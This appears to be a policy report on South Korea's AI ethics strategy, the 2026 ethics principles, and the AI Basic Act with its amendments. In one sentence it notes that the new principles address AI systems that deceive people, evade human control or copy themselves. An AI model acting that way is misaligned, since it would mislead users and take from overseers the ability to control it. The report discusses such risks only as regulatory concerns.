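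The checklists were meant to turn the 2020 national ethics standards into questions that people could answer about their own work. One draft question was whether the developer had used personal data to train the system. It would have filled part of the gap on personal data in TTA's guide, but it would not have covered whether the people concerned had agreed. The ministries also planned an online tool to give feedback on the answers and considered making the checklist part of the voluntary certificate.

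The strategy planned two forums for public debate. MSIT launched the first, an ethics policy forum of academics, companies, civic groups and public bodies, in February 2022, so it counts as delivered. The second was to be a website where anyone could comment, with the checklist for developers as its first topic. Its model was the European AI Alliance, a European Commission online forum with more than 4,000 participants. The website, the checklists, the education framework and the courses are all unresolved.

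### The 2023 plan and the principles of 2026

The government revised its approach before the five years were over. Its October 2023 plan, as reported by Daum News, kept the voluntary certificate but would start with high-risk AI instead of chatbots and smart speakers. It also added watermarking of AI-generated content, which the 2021 strategy does not mention. By then, image and text generators had made fakes much easier to produce. It is unclear from the news report which of the 2021 promises the government dropped.

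A new set of ethics principles followed in August 2026. The relevant ministries (관계부처 합동) based it on Article 27 of the AI Basic Act and intended it for all of society. It keeps human dignity and the common good from the 2020 standards, but replaces the third value, the proper purpose of technology, with the sustainability of humanity. It also replaces the ten earlier requirements with seven principles: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency.

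The last three principles could easily confuse readers of both documents because the Korean word *sinroeseong* has changed meaning. In 2021 it meant trustworthiness in general, including safety and transparency. In 2026 it means reliability, a separate principle alongside those two, and concerns whether a system performs consistently and stays within its purpose and permissions. A company that claims *sinroeseong* may therefore be claiming much less than the 2021 strategy meant by it.

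The new text also covers risks that the strategy barely addressed, including excessive dependence on AI and systems that deceive people, evade human control or copy themselves. Under its privacy provisions, which ScatterLab would not have met, suppliers should collect only the personal data they need, lawfully and for a clear purpose, and let people have their data corrected or deleted.

Experts soon objected that the principles were not enforceable or detailed enough. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI and data policy at Gachon University, told The Korea Times that they declare values but carry no sanctions. He wanted industries and companies to write concrete rules for their own services. An industry official said developers already have to do most of what the principles cover, so the practical effect would be small.

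The complaint that the principles lack force is the weaker of the two. The ministries acknowledge that the principles do not replace legislation, and Korea now has an AI law to impose duties. The official's remark is also less damaging than it sounds, because the company in the Iruda case had not done what developers supposedly do anyway.

The lack of detail is a more serious problem. An annex lists what suppliers, users and government should do under each principle, which is more help than the critics' summary implies, but it rarely gives a developer anything to measure. Under reliability, for example, suppliers should set a minimum performance level and check that the system meets it. They choose the level themselves, so a careless supplier can comply by choosing a low one. The principles also set no order of priority for when two of them conflict, such as when a developer needs sensitive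 personal data to find out whether a system discriminates.

The government plans to add self-checklists for different sectors and guidance based on real cases. The strategy had promised a full set of checklists by 2022. Those may have been written, since new principles would need new questions even if earlier checklists existed. But in August 2026 companies were again waiting for a checklist to go with the national principles.

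## From the strategy to the AI Basic Act

In 2021 the ministries left open whether high-risk AI needed a new law or only changes to existing ones. Lawmakers chose a new law, the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to one, with three abstentions, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026). Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) notes that only the European Union had passed a general AI law before.

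The Act makes some of the strategy's legal proposals binding, merely encourages others and omits the rest.

| 2021 proposal | Place in the Act | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Category of high-risk AI | Article 2 | Defines "high-impact AI" |
| Notice to users before service | Article 31 | Requires it |
| Impact assessment | Article 35 | Encourages it |
| Voluntary certification | Article 30 | Encourages it |
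| Government certification | None | Omits it |
| Right to refuse | None | Omits it |
| Right to an explanation | Articles 3 and 34 | Requires operators to plan for explanations |
| Right to object | None | Omits it, though an official guideline describes a procedure |

### From high-risk to high-impact AI

The strategy proposed a separate category for AI that could pose a "potential risk" to people, but it did not list any systems. The Act sets two conditions. In CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, high-impact AI has "the potential to significantly impact human life, safety, or fundamental rights". It must also work in one of these areas:

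- energy supply
- drinking water
- health care
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests
- judgements that seriously affect a person's rights, such as hiring and loan decisions
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
- student assessment up to secondary school

The government can add further areas by decree.

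The strategy had cited a similar test from a 2020 European Commission white paper, based on both the field and how a system was used in it. But the ministries treated risk as a scale, with more checks for more dangerous products, whereas the Act sets a single threshold and gives operators of any system above it the same basic duties.

The strategy also reproduced the eight high-risk areas in the EU's 2021 proposal. The Korean list overlaps with them on infrastructure, education, hiring, credit and biometrics, but does not name migration, the courts or the management of workers after hiring. It also does not name companion chatbots, so Iruda would probably have fallen outside the category.

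Companies judge for themselves whether they fall within it. If they are unsure, they may ask the minister to confirm their status under Article 33. MSIT's guideline on the duties of high-impact operators describes this request as optional.

### Telling users, and much more

The duty to tell users changed less than any other proposal in the strategy. Article 31 requires operators to notify users "in advance" when a product or service runs on high-impact AI. It also applies this duty to generative AI, which the strategy had not covered. The generative AI rule still might not have applied to Iruda, which picked its replies from a database rather than composing them.

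The weak point of the notice requirement is the word "user". The Act distinguishes users, who receive a product or service, from affected persons, whose life, safety or basic rights it seriously affects. An employer that buys recruitment software could be the user and the job applicant only an affected person, in which case the notice would go to the employer. The strategy illustrated its proposals with AI-assisted surgery, where the patient has the greatest need to know.

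CCIA (2025), an American technology industry association, also found these definitions unclear. It asked MSIT to separate the duties of developers from those of companies that build AI into their own services, and to reserve "user" for the person who finally receives the service. CCIA's members have an interest in narrower duties, but clarifying the definitions might also help patients and applicants.

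Article 34 goes much further than the ministries had proposed. Operators of high-impact AI must have plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users. They must also assign people to supervise the system and keep records of all these measures.

The enforcement decree, which fills in the details of the Act, requires operators to publish the main points at their premises or online, including the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system. Operators may leave out trade secrets. They must keep their evidence for five years. MSIT can set more detailed measures in an official notice, but Article 34 allows it only to recommend that operators follow them.

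### No state certificate

The ministries had promised only to consider government certification for medicine, transport and similar fields, and the Act does not create it. Article 30, titled "Support for verification and certification" (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025), lets MSIT support checks that private bodies carry out voluntarily. Under the article, operators of high-impact AI should try to obtain such a check in advance, and checked products receive the purchasing preference. In practice, the Act supports certificates like TTA's without requiring anyone to hold one.

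Under the AI Basic Act, a Korean operator can put a high-impact system on the market without any certificate, unlike a provider in the EU. This departs clearly from the European model that had prompted the idea of certification.

Medicine and transport are still subject to state control. Medical devices, for instance, have their own laws, which the Act cites in its definition of high-impact AI. Under Article 34, an operator that has already taken equivalent measures under another law is treated as having met the article's requirements. The government can therefore rely on sector regulators, who know more about surgical robots or trains than a general AI certifier would. But hiring and lending software may have no comparable approval process.

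The promise to consider a state certificate counts as delivered. Although the Act does not expressly reject one, lawmakers addressed certification in good time and made a recorded decision to support private schemes.

### Two kinds of impact assessment

Both the strategy and the AI Basic Act include impact assessments, but of different kinds. In the strategy, the ministries wanted to use Article 56 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, an existing law under which the state "may" assess the social effects of influential digital services. The assessment can cover safety, privacy, the digital divide, employment, competition and information security.

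The ministries suggested grading a service's effects on four levels, according to how long they would last and whether people could recover from them. Services at higher levels would face stricter requirements for transparency, explanation and monitoring. The strategy cited Canada's existing four-level scheme for automated government decisions as an example.

Under Article 35 of the AI Basic Act, by contrast, the operator assesses how its own product affects people's basic rights. The operator must try to do this before offering the product, but does not have to complete an assessment. State bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

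Article 35 is useful, but it does not deliver the assessment the ministries planned in the strategy, even in changed form. A company can assess whether its own hiring software discriminates, but it cannot easily judge what happens when most large employers use similar software. Only the state could easily study that. Whether the promised pilot in public services was delivered is unresolved.

### Refusing, understanding and objecting

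When the ministries postponed these three rights for users of high-risk AI, they noted that a draft amendment to the data protection law, published in January 2021, already included all three. The draft granted them only for decisions that relied solely on automated processing of personal data and had legal force or a serious effect on a person's life, body, mind or property.

Lawmakers adopted a version of that draft in 2023, and it took effect in March 2024 as Article 37-2. People can refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects their rights or duties, unless it rests on their consent, a contract or a legal provision. They can also ask for an explanation. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) presents this article as Korea's protection of consent and the right to know in AI matters.

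Article 37-2 applies only to fully automated decisions. Muhayu's AI interviewer, Monster, assesses applicants but leaves the decision to a human evaluator, so a rejected applicant could probably not invoke the article, even if the evaluator simply followed Monster's assessment.

The AI Basic Act fills part of this gap because it covers hiring systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. Article 3 states as a general principle that affected people should be able to receive a meaningful explanation. Article 34 requires a plan for explaining the result and the main criteria behind it, and for outlining the training data, but only as far as technically possible. The Act does not give anyone a right to refuse.

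The details on handling objections are in MSIT's guideline, which says operators should set up a procedure in which, for example, a human expert reviews the decision or staff use the system's logs to explain it. The guideline has no legal force of its own, so an applicant whose objection goes unanswered cannot rely on it alone.

A bill of 2 September 2026 would go further in public services. Twelve lawmakers led by Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party proposed rights to an explanation, to object, to have a decision reviewed and to seek redress, according to ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026). ZDNet Korea does not list a right to refuse. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and order corrections. The bill also provides for conformity assessment of high-risk systems before service, which would bring back something close to the state check that the Act left out.

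The promise to review the three rights counts as delivered, since lawmakers decided what to do about them before the end of 2025. But the strategy deserves little credit, because the data protection draft was already public four months before the strategy came out.

### The smaller legal promises

The four tasks from the December 2020 roadmap are harder to judge. MSIT was to write a guideline with procedures and testing methods that companies could use to supervise their own algorithms. It was also to work with the Fair Trade Commission on criteria for disclosing algorithms without giving away trade secrets. MSIT, the Commission and the broadcasting regulator were to introduce rules against harmful manipulation of platform algorithms.

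The fourth task, due in 2022, was a set of technical standards for medicine and other high-risk fields. Article 21 of the informatization law already required companies whose technology closely affects life and safety to follow standards set by the minister. MSIT had not set any because it thought the industry was too immature.

The AI Basic Act overlaps with three of these tasks. The notice and guideline under Article 34 explain how companies should identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, much like the promised guideline on algorithms. The decree's exception for trade secrets deals with one of the problems the disclosure criteria were meant to solve. The notice also resembles the technical standards, but MSIT can only recommend that companies follow it, while standards under the informatization law would have been binding.

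All of this applies only to high-impact AI, and much of it arrived well after the original dates. None of it covers the platform rules, because shopping rankings and news feeds are not on the Act's list of high-impact uses. The verdict on all four tasks is unresolved because the ministries may have issued separate guidelines, criteria or rules earlier.

### Did the strategy cause the Act?

The Act has links to the strategy but is not necessarily its final product. The proposals are similar, the same ministry was in charge, and MSIT's guideline lists TTA's development guide as one of its three main references, alongside NIST's risk management framework and the EU AI Act.

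The guideline also matches parts of each document to each duty. For managing risks, for example, it cites TTA's requirements on risk planning, governance and explaining the scope of a service. For human supervision, it cites the safe mode. It cites ten of TTA's 15 requirements in all. None of the ten concerns bias, so for fair and representative training data it cites the EU law instead.

The guideline links the strategy to the law, but only in how companies apply Article 34. MSIT wrote it to explain a duty that lawmakers had already created, so it is not evidence of where the duty came from.

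The government did not simply turn its strategy into the AI Basic Act. The first AI bill reached the National Assembly in July 2020, ten months before the strategy. According to Shin & Kim's Korean summary, the Act merged 19 later bills, all sponsored by individual lawmakers, with five from the ruling party, 12 from the opposition and two from both sides. MSIT could still have influenced the drafting.

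Europe clearly influenced both texts. The ministries used the EU proposal as a model in 2021, and the EU had adopted its law by the time the National Assembly voted on the Act. Similarities between the strategy and the Act may therefore come from a common source. 양 describes the Korean law as a mixture of the European emphasis on basic rights and the American emphasis on industry, leaning somewhat towards industry.

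Generative AI accounts for much of what is new in the Act. The notice duty covers it, and MSIT's announcement of the law's passage named high-impact and generative AI as the subjects of the rules on trust. Article 32 adds safety measures for high-performance systems, a category the strategy did not have. A system can fall under both these measures and the high-impact rules, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

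The strategy helped shape the Act and how companies apply it, but Korea would very likely have passed an AI law without the strategy, given the earlier bills, the European example and the spread of generative AI. MSIT might then have had no Korean guide on which to base its advice to companies.

### Enacted in time, in force too late

The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, more than eleven months before the strategy's deadline. It took effect on 22 January 2026, 22 days after the deadline. The delay was partly deliberate, because lawmakers had allowed a year for preparation.

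MSIT was also slow with the subordinate rules. It had planned to prepare them in the first half of 2025, according to Shin & Kim's *MSIT Unveils Key Policy Initiatives in its 2025 Action Plan* (2025), but published a draft decree only in September. The decree took effect along with the Act, and the main guidelines came out at about the same time, as Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* reports.

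The last stage in the strategy's schedule, for both the category of high-risk AI and the protection of users, is to establish the rules and put them into force. The duty to notify users counts as delivered late, because users were not entitled to any notice until the law took effect. On a strict reading the category was late too, but that seems too harsh because companies could read the list of high-risk areas from January 2025, so this report counts it as delivered.

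Even then, the duty had little financial force because the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least one year on administrative fines, during which it would help companies comply. Operators can therefore expect no fines before January 2027. The grace period is reasonable for a law whose guidelines appeared so late, but the first year will reveal little about how strictly the ministry intends to enforce the law.

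Companies needed MSIT's support desk, which had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, 212 of them about transparency duties, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). They were also still confused about what counted as high-impact AI. In October the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, proposed 19 changes to the rules. It objected that AI used only inside a company faced the same regulation as services for customers, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026).

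The lobby's complaint is weaker than it sounds, at least for hiring, because recruitment software may be internal to the company but can still keep an outsider from getting a job. In *통합적 접근의 명암* (September 2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, made the better objection that high-impact status brings reporting duties that add administrative work without making companies more accountable. Article 34 does mostly require plans and documents, although publicly naming a responsible supervisor is more than paperwork.

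Critics also complain that the law has no adequate procedure for deciding who is liable, or for compensating victims, when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident, according to 김 (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

### Amendments before and after the start

Lawmakers amended the Act before it took effect. On 30 December 2025 they merged nine bills into a first amendment, which mainly gave a legal basis to initiatives announced since the law passed, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). The amendment covered a renamed presidential committee, a national research institute and the use of AI in the public sector.

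Some of these changes took effect with the Act in January 2026 and the rest on 21 July. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes draft rules that would count job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region among the groups with poor access to AI. The amendment therefore focused more on spreading AI than on controlling its risks.

The government's priorities were similar in the basic plan for 2026–2028, published in February 2026. The plan has 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, and its goal is to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. One recommendation is for the privacy regulator to prepare safeguards by the end of 2027 against leaks from high-impact AI that learns from personal data. The plan generally names a responsible ministry and a deadline, often a particular quarter, so it will be easier to check than the 2021 strategy.

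Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Several would strengthen protection. One would add systems that assign work or manage staff to the high-impact category, closing the gap between hiring and employment. Another would let the state designate and manage AI models that threaten national security or public safety. A third would make operators set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Other bills would loosen the rules, for instance by exempting simple photo editing from the duty to label AI-generated content.

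MSIT was working on its own changes. In March 2026 it set up a study group of about 50 people, divided into sections for legal scholars, industry and civil society. A smaller group began turning their ideas into draft articles in September, and MSIT planned to pursue the reform in the fourth quarter. The National Information Society Agency, which supports the work, was considering alternative versions of articles on which the sections sharply disagreed.

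On 6 November 2026 the presidential committee decided that, except in defence and security, the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The government is therefore less likely to support Cha's separate law on explanation and review. The rights in it could still be added to the AI Basic Act, where they would also be easier to extend to private employers and lenders.
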